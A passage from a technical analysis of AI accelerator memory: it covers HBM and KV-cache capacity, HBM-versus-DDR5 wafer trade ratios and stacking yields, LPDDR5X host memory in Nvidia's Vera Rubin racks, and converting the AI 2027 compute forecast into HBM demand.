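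Memory capacity, as distinct from bandwidth, is plentiful in this example. Kimi's designers compressed its cache to 0.28 GB for 8,000 tokens, a seventh of what Qwen3-32B needs, although Kimi has about 30 times as many weights. At the crossover of 869 users, the weights and caches together fill less than 0.75 TB of the rack's 13.4 TB.

Agents use much more memory. At 128,000 tokens, a Kimi cache is about 4.5 GB. An agent often pauses to run a program or wait for a search, then needs the same cache again. SemiAnalysis says long agent sessions strain HBM capacity, so operators have to move caches to ordinary DRAM and solid-state drives.

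Comparing the B300 with the B200 comes close to testing how much extra memory capacity helps. In 72-chip racks, the two have the same bandwidth and the same value in H100e at 8 bits, but the B300 has 50% more memory and 50% more 4-bit arithmetic. SemiAnalysis measured up to 2.83 times the throughput on the B300 when running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, and attributes the gain to the extra memory. The extra arithmetic alone could have produced at most a 1.5-fold gain. The extra memory could produce a larger one because all of it goes to caches. At 4 bits the weights occupy 0.8 TB, which leaves about 0.74 TB for caches on eight B200s and 1.5 TB on eight B300s. The 2.83-fold gain was the largest in the comparison, and other settings gained less.

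Rubin is harder to fit into the objection. It has the same 288 GB of memory as the B300, but 2.4 times the bandwidth and 2.3 times the dense 4-bit arithmetic, so bandwidth has kept pace with arithmetic. Nvidia reports up to 30 times the B300's throughput per megawatt on an agent benchmark at 160 tokens a second per user. That speed favors Rubin, since a chip with less bandwidth can serve few users so quickly. Still, users who want fast answers benefit from a chip that generates text so much faster with the same memory capacity.

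The fall in memory per H100e is a real saving for some work. Prefill leaves most of a chip's bandwidth unused, and Patel and colleagues call the HBM wasted during it. In 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill with 20 PFLOPS at 4 bits and 128 GB of GDDR7, the cheaper memory used in gaming cards. It would have counted as 10 H100e without using any HBM. Nvidia's current list of Rubin racks does not include it.

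So the balance depends on what the scenario's chips are doing. In Dean's breakdown for the end of 2027, the leading company uses 45% of its compute to generate training data, run AI researchers, serve customers and monitor, all of which is inference. Another 20% goes to training, nearly all of it the later stages in which models learn largely from text they generate. The remaining 35% goes to research experiments. At least half of the compute is therefore generating text, so the objection seems mostly right for AI 2027: memory per H100e matters to what the scenario's AIs can do, even if the scenario needs less HBM than 80 GB per H100e would suggest.

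### From H100-equivalents to running copies

Many scenarios also estimate how many copies of an AI a company can run. Dean's estimate uses memory capacity and bandwidth as well as H100e. He assumes that by 2027 the leading company will have designed its own inference chip, with the arithmetic throughput of 100 H100s, 17.8 TB of HBM and 720 TB/s of bandwidth. A model with 10 trillion weights takes up 5 TB at 4 bits each. Dean reserves 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for the caches of 440 copies at 20,000 tokens each. The chip reads all 16 TB of weights and caches to generate one token for every copy, so each copy produces 45 tokens a second. A thousand of these chips, or 100,000 H100e, run 440,000 copies. This setting has the most copies and the lowest speed in Dean's range.

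That is 25 GB of cache per copy. Dean's model has 250 layers with 50,000 numbers in each, and its uncompressed cache would need 250 GB at 4 bits. The estimate therefore assumes a tenfold reduction in cache size, which is reasonable for a recent model.

The hardware assumption is more doubtful. Dean's chip has 178 GB of HBM per H100e, more than five times Rubin's 33 GB when H100e are counted at 8 bits. If the company's 100,000 H100e were Rubins instead, they would fill 157 racks of 72 chips. Each rack has 20.7 TB of HBM, which after the weights and the same 10% reserve leaves room for about 545 copies, each producing 74 tokens a second. The company could then run about 86,000 copies, a fifth of Dean's number, and they would produce a third as many tokens in total. If Rubin's H100e are counted at 16 bits, the same 100,000 H100e would fill 343 racks and run 187,000 copies.

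Benchmarks show an even looser connection. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, replays recorded sessions of coding agents to find how many a system can run at once while meeting speed targets. Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per B300 and 1.4 per H200 on this test. Scaling the H200's result by 8-bit H100e would predict 3.5 agents per B300, and scaling it by memory would predict 2.8. Both predictions are too low because DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights fill most of the memory in an eight-chip H200 server before the first agent starts, while 72 linked B300s can share one copy of the weights.

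Forecasts can also start from memory. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) converted projected HBM shipments for 2025 to 2027 into B300-equivalents and multiplied by the number of agents per chip. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they get 1.9 billion agents. At 57.5 agents per chip, that implies about 33 million B300s with 9.5 EB of HBM. With today's most capable models, the same hardware would do the work of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that runs continuously works 4.2 times as many hours as an employee, so this is equivalent to 33 to 167 million agents, or one to five per chip.

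The choice of model thus changes the answer by a factor of 11 to 57, more than any choice of unit in the tables above. Starting from HBM also introduces a bias, because a Rubin and a B300 carry the same memory and so count equally in gigabytes, although a Rubin can generate text at least twice as fast.

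## Why a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times the wafer area of DDR5

Memory makers call the wafer area needed for a gigabyte of HBM, divided by the area needed for a gigabyte of DDR5, the trade ratio. At a ratio of three, a factory gives up three gigabytes of DDR5 for every gigabyte of HBM it makes. The ratio depends on how much silicon each gigabit takes up and on the yield, the share of dies that end up in a working product:

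trade ratio = (HBM die area per gigabit ÷ DDR5 die area per gigabit) × (DDR5 yield ÷ HBM yield)

If HBM takes twice the area per gigabit and its yield is two-thirds of DDR5's, the ratio is 2 × 1.5, or 3.

### Larger dies for the same bits

SK Hynix's HBM3, the generation used on the H100, holds 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, while its DDR4, the predecessor of DDR5, holds 0.296, according to Patel and colleagues. The same amount of data therefore takes 1.85 times as much silicon in HBM3. They attribute the difference to through-silicon vias (TSVs), the stack's vertical connections. A die cannot store data where a via passes through it.

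Bandwidth also takes up area. A DRAM die consists of banks, blocks of memory that can work in parallel, and HBM gets its speed by running many of them at once. A DDR5 die has 32 banks, an HBM3E die has 128 and an HBM4 die has 256. In *Hot Chips 2026*, James (2026) reports from a conference talk by Raghu Sreeramaneni, an HBM designer at Micron, that an HBM3E die can supply 256 GB/s, compared with about 8 GB/s for a DDR5 die. Moving 32 times as much data takes more internal wiring and power lines, which leave less room for memory cells.

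HBM4 doubles the number of data connections, which makes the die larger again. This is one reason TrendForce (2025) expected HBM4 to sell at a premium of more than 30%.

### Losses in thinning and stacking

To make HBM, a manufacturer etches holes into a DRAM wafer and fills them with metal to form vias. It then attaches the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds the back down until the metal shows, and adds solder bumps to both sides. Only the top die in a stack can omit the vias and the second set of bumps.

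The dies have to be ground very thin. The current industry standard allows a stack 775 micrometres high, the thickness of a single unground wafer. A 12-high stack has 13 layers including the base die, so each layer can average only about 60 micrometres, including the solder gap. The lower dies must be thinner than that because the top die has to stay thick enough to survive later handling. Dies this thin warp and break easily.

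Every die the manufacturer adds to a stack is another chance to ruin the whole stack. If each bond succeeds with probability p and the stack has n bonds, then

stacking yield = pⁿ

A 12-high stack has twelve bonds, one for each DRAM die. If each bond has a 99% chance of succeeding, the stack's yield is 0.99¹², or 89%. (Patel and colleagues give 87% for this example, slightly less than their formula produces.) The good dies in a failed stack usually can't be recovered, so the manufacturer uses 13.5 good dies for every 12 it sells.

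| Yield per bond | 8-high | 12-high | 16-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |

The formula treats each bond as independent, so it overestimates the yield of tall stacks. Patel and colleagues point out that small flaws add up, so slight tilts in several layers can spoil the layers above even if each tilt is harmless on its own.

Stacking losses explain only a small part of the threefold difference. A 99% yield per bond raises the wafer area per gigabyte by 13%, and a 98% yield raises it by 27%. Patel and colleagues think more of the yield problem arises earlier, on the wafer, partly because the vias have to deliver enough power to the top of the stack. For HBM3E, SK Hynix put almost six times as many power vias on each die as before, which reduced voltage loss in the stack by up to 75%.

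### The base die

Each stack also has a base die, which connects the DRAM dies to the accelerator. If the base die is as large as a DRAM die and comes from the same factory, an 8-high stack needs nine dies of silicon for eight dies of memory, or 12.5% extra, while a 12-high stack needs 8% extra. At a 99% yield per bond, this smaller overhead almost exactly offsets the additional stacking losses, so moving from 8-high to 12-high stacks should have barely changed the wafer area per gigabyte. At a 98% yield, the move would have raised the area by about 4%.

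However, not all base dies use a memory maker's capacity. TrendForce noted in 2025 that some manufacturers were moving to base dies made like logic chips. Micron makes both the base and DRAM dies for its HBM4 but is working with TSMC on HBM4E, the next generation, according to Futurum's *Micron Q4 FY 2025 Earnings Top Estimates on DRAM and HBM Strength*. A base die from TSMC uses logic wafers, so it doesn't reduce the capacity available for DDR5.

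### Rebuilding the ratio from 2024 figures

In May 2024, TrendForce's *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer* (2024) put HBM's wafer area at 60% more than that of other DRAM and its yield at around 50–60%. These numbers are more than two years old and describe the early production of HBM3E, so they are useful as history and not as a guide to yields in 2026. At the middle of the yield range, they give

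1.6 ÷ 0.55 = 2.9

with a range of 2.7 to 3.2. This is close to the usual figure of three, but it assumes that every DDR5 die works. If DDR5 yields 90%, which is an assumption, the ratio falls to 2.6.

TrendForce's 60% may be a little low. SK Hynix's densities imply a ratio of 1.85, which with the same yields gives 1.85 × 0.9 ÷ 0.55, or 3.0, though this calculation is weakened by comparing HBM3 with DDR4. TrendForce also doesn't specify whether its yield includes stacking losses. If it doesn't, both results are too low. The published figures support a ratio between 2.5 and 3.5 but aren't precise enough to narrow it much further.

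The formula also implies that the ratio should fall as HBM yields improve. If HBM dies were 60% larger than DDR5 dies, and yields were 80% for HBM and 90% for DDR5, the ratio would be only 1.8. If the ratio is still about three, either HBM yields have improved little or HBM dies have grown enough to offset the improvement.

### Micron's three to one

Most public statements of the ratio come from Micron. Its *Fiscal Q2 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (March 2024) state that HBM3E uses about three times the wafer supply of DDR5 to produce the same number of bits "in the same technology node". A node is a generation of manufacturing process, and Micron's recent nodes (1-alpha, 1-beta and 1-gamma) are each denser than the last. Chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra said on the same call that the ratio was common across the industry, according to Insider Monkey's transcript.

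| Date | What Micron compared with DDR5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | HBM3E | about 3 |
| June 2025 | HBM4 | more than 3 |
| June 2025 | HBM4E | higher again, towards 4 |
| December 2025 | HBM in general | 3, rising with each generation |
| May 2026 | HBM in general | more than 3, rising |
| August 2026 | HBM3E | about 3 |

Mehrotra gave the June 2025 figures in answer to an analyst, in the call transcript *MU (2025 - Q3)* (2025), and said HBM4's ratio is higher because its die is larger. The December figure is from Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). Otto (2026) reports the May figure in *Micron*, quoting it from Manish Bhatia, who runs Micron's operations and was comparing HBM with conventional DRAM as a whole.

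The ratio of about three that Sreeramaneni gave in August compares HBM3E with DDR5, according to James, although Micron had been shipping HBM4 for five months by then. ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes the slide in the same way. Asked whether newer parts narrow the gap, Sreeramaneni replied that it was "definitely not getting better". The August figure is therefore consistent with the earlier ones. Micron puts the ratio at about three for HBM3E, somewhat more for HBM4 and close to four for HBM4E, but it hasn't published an exact number for HBM4.

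Micron has an interest in this account, because a high ratio suggests scarce memory and high prices to investors. Independent evidence is limited but supports a similar ratio. *Five Fun HBM Facts*, by the memory analyst Mark Webb, puts the cost of HBM3 at about four times that of DDR5, or 3.5 times in Webb's model. Cost includes stacking and testing as well as silicon, so these figures are consistent with an area ratio of about three.

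The ratio also depends on which node the DDR5 is made on. Micron makes HBM4 on 1-beta, but its newer 1-gamma node fits 30% more bits on the same area, so a ratio of three against 1-beta DDR5 becomes 3.9 against 1-gamma DDR5. The right ratio depends on what the factory would otherwise have made. A 1-beta line that switches to HBM immediately loses 1-beta DDR5 output, but over a few years the same space and money could have gone into 1-gamma DDR5.

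In 2024 SK Hynix and Micron made HBM3E on 1-beta processes, while Samsung used the older 1-alpha, according to TrendForce. This difference affects how much HBM each company gets from a wafer, but a ratio that compares HBM and DDR5 on the same node leaves it out.

HBM output per wafer can rise even as the trade ratio rises, because DDR5 gets denser too. Bhatia said that Micron would move to 1-gamma with HBM4E in 2027. Suppose that the ratio is 3.3 for HBM4 on 1-beta and 4 for HBM4E on 1-gamma, and that a wafer yields 1.3 times as many gigabytes of DDR5 on 1-gamma as on 1-beta. A wafer would then yield 1.3 × 3.3 ÷ 4 = 1.07 times as many gigabytes of HBM4E as of HBM4. The gain could be larger. Wccftech's *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* reports that SK Hynix's HBM4E fits 48 GB in a 12-high stack, which makes 4 GB per die instead of 3. If die size and yield stay the same, a wafer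 holds a third more gigabytes of HBM. The ratio is therefore a good measure of how much other memory the industry gives up to make HBM, but a poor guide to how many accelerators it can equip.

### A package that is mostly memory

At Hot Chips, Sreeramaneni also described a package with two GPUs and eight 12-high stacks of HBM4, as in Rubin. Memory makes up about 90% of the package's silicon and has more than eight times the area of the GPUs, according to TrendForce's *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (2026).

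Counting the dies is a way to check this. Eight stacks of twelve DRAM dies and one base die make 104 memory dies, against two GPU dies. Fireside Alpha (2026), in *Hot Chips ‘26*, quotes Sreeramaneni as describing each GPU as about the size of a reticle field, the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once. That is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², so the two GPUs cover 1,716 mm². For memory to cover eight times as much, the average memory die must measure

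8 × 1,716 ÷ 104 = 132 mm²

With GPU dies the size of the H100's 814 mm², 125 mm² would be enough.

These sizes are plausible, but Micron's own slide suggests slightly smaller dies. According to ServeTheHome, the slide gave a total of over 12,000 mm², though it's unclear from ServeTheHome's description whether this includes the GPUs. If the total is 12,000 mm² of memory alone, each die measures 115 mm² and the memory covers seven times the area of the GPUs. If it includes the GPUs, each die measures 99 mm² and the multiple is six. The claimed multiple of eight is therefore right only if "over 12,000" means nearly 14,000 mm² of memory, or if the GPUs are smaller than a full reticle field. A multiple of seven or eight seems right, and either would make memory 88 or 89% of the silicon, close to the claimed 90%.

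The H100 has about 5.5 times as much memory die area as compute die area by the same count. At SK Hynix's HBM3 density, a 16-gigabit die measures 100 mm², and the H100 has 45 memory dies, including base dies, and one 814 mm² compute die.

These die sizes also narrow the earlier estimate that Rubin's memory needs 2.4 to 3.6 times the wafer area of the H100's. The H100's 40 DRAM dies cover 4,000 mm², while Rubin's 96 dies, at 115 to 132 mm² each, cover 11,000 to 12,700 mm². At equal yields, Rubin's memory therefore needs about three times the wafer area, and denser DRAM has saved only a little silicon.

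### Good gigabytes per wafer

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 70,686 mm², some of which is lost because rectangular dies do not fit neatly into a circle. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies is

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a die of 130 mm², this gives 544 − 58, or about 485 dies. Each 24-gigabit die holds 3 GB, so the wafer holds 1,455 GB before any losses.

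| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a 24-gigabit die | 150 mm² | 130 mm² | 115 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 420 | 485 | 550 |
| Gigabytes before losses | 1,260 | 1,455 | 1,650 |
| Yield, from wafer to finished stack | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Good gigabytes per wafer | 630 | 950 | 1,320 |
| Rubins per wafer | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Wafers for a million Rubins | 460,000 | 300,000 | 220,000 |

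The low case uses the density of SK Hynix's HBM3 and the bottom of TrendForce's 2024 yield range. It is probably too pessimistic for 2026. The die area in the middle case is close to what Sreeramaneni's factor of eight requires. The die area in the high case is the slide's 12,000 mm² divided by 104 dies.

The yields in the middle and high cases are assumptions. A yield of 65% allows for some improvement since 2024, despite taller stacks. Reaching 80% would require about 90% good dies on the wafer and 99% success per bond. Bhatia said in May 2026 that HBM4 yields were improving faster than expected, but no supplier publishes them. Yield accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gap between the low and high cases on a logarithmic scale, so a reliable yield figure would narrow the range more than a reliable die size would.

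If the memory maker also makes the base dies, and each uses as much wafer area as a DRAM die, the good gigabytes fall by 8%, from 950 to about 870 in the middle case. Losses in the final CoWoS assembly can also reduce the usable memory. If 5% of finished packages fail, for example, about 900 of the middle case's 950 GB end up in working accelerators.

As a rough check, with 1 GB dies and a 90% yield, a wafer at SK Hynix's DDR4 density would supply about 2,200 GB of working memory. The middle case of 950 GB of HBM4 per wafer, at a trade ratio of three, implies 2,850 GB for a DDR5 wafer, about 30% more than for DDR4. But DDR5 on 1-beta is about two process generations newer than this DDR4, and Micron's latest generation alone increased density by 30%, so a DDR5 wafer probably supplies more than 2,850 GB. If so, either a wafer supplies somewhat more than 950 GB of HBM4, or HBM4's trade ratio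 is above three, as Micron maintains.

### Applying the ratio only once

The trade ratio measures how much DDR5 a factory gives up for each gigabyte of HBM it makes. The gigabytes-per-wafer figure for HBM already accounts for its larger dies and lower yield, so a calculation that starts from HBM wafers would count them twice if it also divided by three.

If a memory maker runs 10,000 wafers a month for HBM, in the middle case it produces 10,000 wafers × 12 months × 950 GB per wafer, or 0.114 EB a year, enough for about 400,000 Rubins. At a ratio of three, the same wafers could have produced 0.34 EB of DDR5. Dividing the HBM output by three would count the ratio twice and leave only enough for 130,000 Rubins. Multiplying the 10,000 wafers by three would also count it twice, overstating the wafers used.

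TrendForce's 2024 report forecast that HBM would take 35% of the wafers on advanced DRAM processes by the end of that year. Because this is a share of wafers, it already accounts for the larger wafer area HBM needs per gigabyte. Multiplying it by three would count that area twice and give HBM an impossible 105% of the wafers.

A share of bits, on the other hand, does need the ratio. If HBM makes up a share s of all DRAM bits and the trade ratio is R, its share of wafers is

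wafer share = R × s ÷ (R × s + 1 − s)

In September 2024 Micron expected HBM to grow from 1.5% of the industry's DRAM bits in 2023 to about 6% in 2025, according to the transcript in Platform Aeronaut's *MU Q4 2024 Earnings*. If each HBM bit takes three times the wafer area, HBM's share of wafers would rise from 4% to 16%. TrendForce forecast that advanced processes would take about 40% of all DRAM wafers at the end of 2024 and that HBM would take 35% of those, which gives a similar share of 14%.

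Webb puts HBM at 11% of DRAM bits and expects about 20% within four years. At a ratio of three, HBM's share of DRAM wafers would rise from 27% to 43%. If the ratio reaches four by then, the share would be half. These wafer shares are somewhat too high because the formula treats all other DRAM as if it were as dense as DDR5, and older types need more wafers per gigabyte.

Patel and colleagues note that the industry now quotes HBM capacity as TSV capacity, the number of wafers that a company's via-making tools can process. These are HBM wafers, so the trade ratio doesn't apply to them. The figure may need a small upward correction, because the top die of each stack needs no vias. If the manufacturer makes the top dies on separate wafers, eleven TSV wafers can support twelve wafers of DRAM dies in 12-high stacks.

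## The ordinary DRAM that each accelerator also needs

An accelerator needs a host processor (CPU) to run the operating system, prepare data and hand out work. The CPU uses ordinary DRAM as its own memory. In the Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's 72-chip Rubin rack, each Vera CPU serves two Rubin GPUs. Nvidia originally planned to give each CPU 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X, a low-power DRAM developed for phones. That is 2.7 times the HBM on its two GPUs, so counting only HBM leaves out much of the memory each accelerator needs.

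### What the host memory holds

Vera's tasks include scheduling work, routing KV caches and running the environments used to train models by reinforcement learning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The LPDDR5X holds the programs and data for these tasks.

The same memory also holds the caches of paused agents, which frees HBM for other users. Deleting those caches would also free HBM, but the GPUs would have to process each conversation again from the start. Vera reads its memory at 1.2 TB/s, about a thirtieth as fast as its two GPUs read theirs, which is too slow for generating text but fast enough for storing caches. Kimi K2.6's 4.5 GB cache for 128,000 tokens would take about 4 milliseconds to read back.

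Once Kimi's weights are loaded, the rack's HBM has room for about 4,500 caches of that size. The host memory as first planned could hold another 12,000 if it held nothing else. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, point out that host memory is limited too and each CPU's memory is tied to its own server. Nvidia has therefore designed another layer of cache storage on solid-state drives, which use flash memory instead of DRAM.

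### Competition for the same wafers

The three big HBM makers also make LPDDR5X, so it competes with HBM for wafers just as DDR5 does. Nvidia has also chosen the Taiwanese company Nanya as an LPDDR5X supplier for Vera Rubin, according to Wccftech's *Nvidia taps Taiwanese Nanya Tech LPDDR5X memory for Vera Rubin platform*. Nanya is not one of those three, so its LPDDR5X probably competes less directly with HBM for wafers.

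Nvidia's LPDDR orders are large even by the standards of the phone industry. DIGITIMES calculated in April 2026 that one rack, as first planned, would use as much LPDDR5X as about 4,500 premium smartphones with 12 GB each, or more than 60 phones per GPU. Counterpoint Research warned in November 2025 that Nvidia's move to LPDDR made it a customer on the scale of a major phone maker. *Nvidia shift to smartphone-style memory could double server-memory prices by end-2026* (The Star, 2025) reports that memory makers were then considering whether to divert more factory capacity to LPDDR. *NVIDIA LPDDR需求大增 2027年採購量恐超越蘋果與三星* (DIGITIMES, 2026) cites a forecast that Nvidia will pass Apple and Samsung in 2027 to become the world's largest LPDDR buyer.

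### The NVL72 rack in wafer terms

The rack's HBM comes to 72 GPUs × 288 GB, or 20.7 TB. Each of its 36 CPUs has eight sockets for SOCAMMs, small removable modules of LPDDR5X. With the largest modules, of 192 GB, the rack has

36 CPUs × 8 modules × 192 GB = 55.3 TB

of LPDDR5X. Nvidia lists 54 TB, apparently because it rounds each CPU's 1,536 GB down to 1.5 TB before multiplying. Analysts have since reported that Nvidia is switching to 96 GB modules, which halves the total to 27.6 TB.

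To compare these amounts in wafers, we multiply the HBM by the trade ratio of about three. In the table below, we assume that LPDDR5X takes the same area per gigabyte as DDR5, and we measure wafer demand in units of the area needed for one terabyte of DDR5.

The two Grace Blackwell racks, GB200 and GB300, are a useful comparison because they also have 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia lists 17 TB of LPDDR5X for each. The HBM figures are physical capacities, which are slightly higher than the usable capacities Nvidia publishes for these two racks.

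| | GB200 | GB300 | Vera Rubin as planned | Vera Rubin as reportedly revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 13.8 TB | 20.7 TB | 20.7 TB | 20.7 TB |
| LPDDR5X | 17.3 TB | 17.3 TB | 55.3 TB | 27.6 TB |
| LPDDR5X per GPU | 240 GB | 240 GB | 768 GB | 384 GB |
| Wafer demand of HBM | 41.5 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| Wafer demand of LPDDR5X | 17.3 | 17.3 | 55.3 | 27.6 |
| HBM's share of wafer demand | 71% | 78% | 53% | 69% |

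An audit of HBM alone would therefore cover about half of the original Vera Rubin design's wafer demand and a little over two-thirds of the revised design's. Including the host memory means multiplying the HBM wafers by 1.9 for the original design and by 1.4 for the revised one.

The ratio of host memory to HBM fell from the GB200 to the GB300, because Nvidia added HBM and left the LPDDR5X unchanged. The original Vera Rubin design would have more than tripled the ratio. After the reported cut to its LPDDR5X, the Vera Rubin rack has 1.33 GB of LPDDR5X per gigabyte of HBM, close to the GB200's 1.25. Each GPU still has 60% more host memory than in either Grace Blackwell rack.

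These shares depend on the trade ratio and on the area assumed for LPDDR5X. At a ratio of 2.5, HBM makes up 48% of the original design's wafer demand and 65% of the revised one's. At a ratio of four, it makes up 60% and 75%. If LPDDR5X takes 20% more area per gigabyte than DDR5, the shares are the same as at a ratio of 2.5. HBM4's trade ratio is probably above three, so the HBM shares in the table may be a few points too low.

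At 950 good gigabytes per wafer, the HBM for a million Rubins takes about 300,000 wafers. The LPDDR5X would have added about 270,000 wafers under the original plan, and adds about 135,000 after the cut. The same number of wafers can therefore supply 31% more revised racks than original ones, although each GPU has as much HBM as before.

Some racks contain a little more DRAM than this. Chu and colleagues describe an optional networking processor, BlueField-4, with 128 GB of LPDDR5X. Installing one in each of the rack's 18 trays would add 2.3 TB. Most large cloud companies are likely to replace BlueField-4 with cheaper parts or their own designs.

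### How the halving came about

In February 2026, Chu and colleagues listed two module sizes for Vera, 192 and 128 GB. The smaller size would have given the rack 36.9 TB, so the revised configuration is below the previous minimum.

SemiAnalysis reported the cut from 55 to 28 TB in early June. Investors took it as a sign of weaker demand for AI memory, and Micron's shares fell 13% in a day, according to 董's *“黑色星期五”的导火索？*. TechNews' *打臉輝達記憶體需求砍半傳聞 黃仁勳：短缺沒盡頭* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang rejected the idea that Nvidia's memory demand had halved and said there was no end to the shortage.

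TrendForce also attributed the change to supply. *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration, Highlighting Persistent LPDRAM Supply Constraints* (June 10, 2026) estimated that Nvidia would receive only about 60% of the LPDDR it needed under the three big suppliers' preliminary plans for 2027, with limited room for that share to rise. According to TrendForce, Nvidia put less memory beside each CPU so that it could make more CPUs, and its total demand did not fall.

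The arithmetic fits this explanation. If Nvidia had kept the original configuration and spread the shortfall evenly, it could have equipped only 60 of every 100 planned racks, however much HBM it had. With half the memory per CPU, the same supply is enough for 120 racks. The cut more than covers the estimated shortfall and leaves some LPDDR5X for additional CPUs.

Cost was probably a reason too. The brokerage GF Securities estimated that the original amount of LPDDR5X would have cost about $1.2 million per rack, against $586,000 after the cut and $293,000 if Nvidia reduced it to a quarter of the original. Zafar (2026), in *NVIDIA Trims Vera Rubin Memory as HBM4 Prices Threaten to Eat 29%*, also reports the brokerage's estimate that memory would have made up 29% of the cost of the rack's parts without the change, while Nvidia prefers 20%.

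Accounts of that estimate differ on what another figure, $2.1 million, covers. It is more likely the cost of all the memory, which would put the total for all parts at about $7.2 million. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity as Memory Costs Near 29%* (2026) gives it as the cost of all the parts, but 29% of $2.1 million is about $0.6 million, half the cost of the LPDDR5X alone. If $2.1 million is the memory cost, halving the LPDDR5X lowers memory's share to about 22%. Cutting it to a quarter of the original amount would lower the share to 19%, just under Nvidia's preferred level, so a second cut is plausible on cost grounds.

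The same figures imply prices of about $21 per gigabyte for LPDDR5X and $45 for HBM4. If a wafer yields three times as many gigabytes of LPDDR5X as of HBM, it would bring in about 40% more revenue as LPDDR5X. Memory makers would then have had little financial reason to shift wafers from LPDDR5X to HBM, unless HBM prices rose or long-term contracts required it.

Nvidia has not published the 28 TB figure. Its earlier specifications, reproduced in Wccftech's *Nvidia Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*, gave 54 TB per rack and 1.5 TB per CPU. By October 2026, Nvidia had changed the CPU figure to "up to" 1.5 TB, as HardverFokusz.hu's *Módosultak az NVIDIA Vera Rubin specifikációi* (2026) noted. The new wording allows for smaller modules but does not show that they are standard. Zafar describes the cut as a change to the default configuration, so some customers may still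 get the larger modules.

For wafer estimates, the revised 28 TB seems the better default, since SemiAnalysis, TrendForce and GF Securities all report it. Nvidia's maximum is useful as an upper bound. Its specifications for a 100-megawatt data center with 40,000 Rubins list 12 petabytes (PB, a thousand terabytes) of HBM and up to 30 PB of LPDDR5X. Treating the 30 PB as the installed amount would probably overestimate the host memory by a factor of two.

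### Other servers, and more CPUs per accelerator

Nvidia's eight-chip servers usually have Intel or AMD CPUs with DDR5, on modules called RDIMMs. Cloud companies and server makers reduced the RDIMM capacity of their servers in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026). TrendForce doesn't say how large these cuts were or separate AI servers from ordinary ones, so the change in gigabytes per accelerator can't be calculated from its report.

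The number of CPUs per accelerator may matter more than the size of the modules. Agents run programs, call tools and move data between steps, and CPUs do most of this work. TrendForce (2026) expects the ratio of CPU to GPU work in agent systems to rise from the traditional 1:4 or 1:8 to about 1:1. An NVL72 rack has one CPU for every two GPUs.

Nvidia also sells CPU-only racks with 256 Vera processors and up to 400 TB of LPDDR5X, about as much as seven NVL72 racks would hold under the original plan. These racks have no HBM, so a count of accelerator memory would leave them out. GF Securities expects Nvidia to use 96 GB modules in them as well, which would cut each rack to about 197 TB.

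If an operator installed one CPU rack for every seven NVL72 racks, it would have almost exactly one CPU per GPU. Even with the smaller modules, that gives about 780 GB of LPDDR5X per GPU, compared with 768 GB in the original NVL72 design. The additional CPUs would cancel the saving from the smaller modules, and HBM's share of wafer demand would fall back to just over half. But some of these CPUs would replace ordinary servers that already run agents' tools, so not all of their memory would be new demand.

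## Turning a scenario's chips into memory: the AI 2027 forecast worked through

Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027 gives the area and performance of the chips the industry produces each year, so it can be converted into memory in more than one way. For 2027, these methods give about 2 to 3.6 exabytes of HBM. Counting each compute die as a whole package would wrongly give 7.2 exabytes.

### How the forecast treats HBM

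Dean expected that each year chips would do 1.35 times as much arithmetic per unit of area and the industry would produce 1.65 times as much chip area. Together, these would make total computing power grow roughly 2.25 times a year.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chip area, in millions of H100 dies | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Performance per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
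| New computing power, in millions of H100e | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock at year end, in millions of H100e | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

The first two rows multiply to the third, apart from rounding.

To get the 1.65, Dean looked for the bottleneck among logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM. He ruled out logic wafers because AI accelerators had taken at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023. Even if chip production doubled every year, accelerators would need no more than about 40% of those lines by 2027. (After 2027 he expected logic wafers to become the limit and to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25 times a year.)

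That left packaging and HBM. Memory makers had reportedly expanded their HBM lines 2.5-fold in 2024, while SK Hynix projected that demand would grow only 1.6-fold a year after that. Dean guessed that production would double each year, then divided by 1.2 because 12-high and 16-high stacks are harder to make than 8-high ones. That gives 1.67, which he reports as 1.65. He made the same two guesses for CoWoS packaging and got the same result.

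His choice of bottlenecks has held up. Epoch AI found that AI chips used nearly all HBM and CoWoS capacity in 2025 but little of the advanced logic capacity.

The production forecast never multiplies the number of chips by the gigabytes of memory on each, although Dean had the numbers to do it. His section on AI researchers lists 192 GB for the B200, 768 GB for one version of Rubin Ultra and 17.8 TB for the inference chip he imagines the leading company designing, but he used these figures only to work out how many copies of a model fit on the hardware. In the production forecast, 1.65 times as much HBM means 1.65 times as much chip area, which is true only if memory per unit of area stays the same.

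### Whether the discount of 1.2 covers the extra memory

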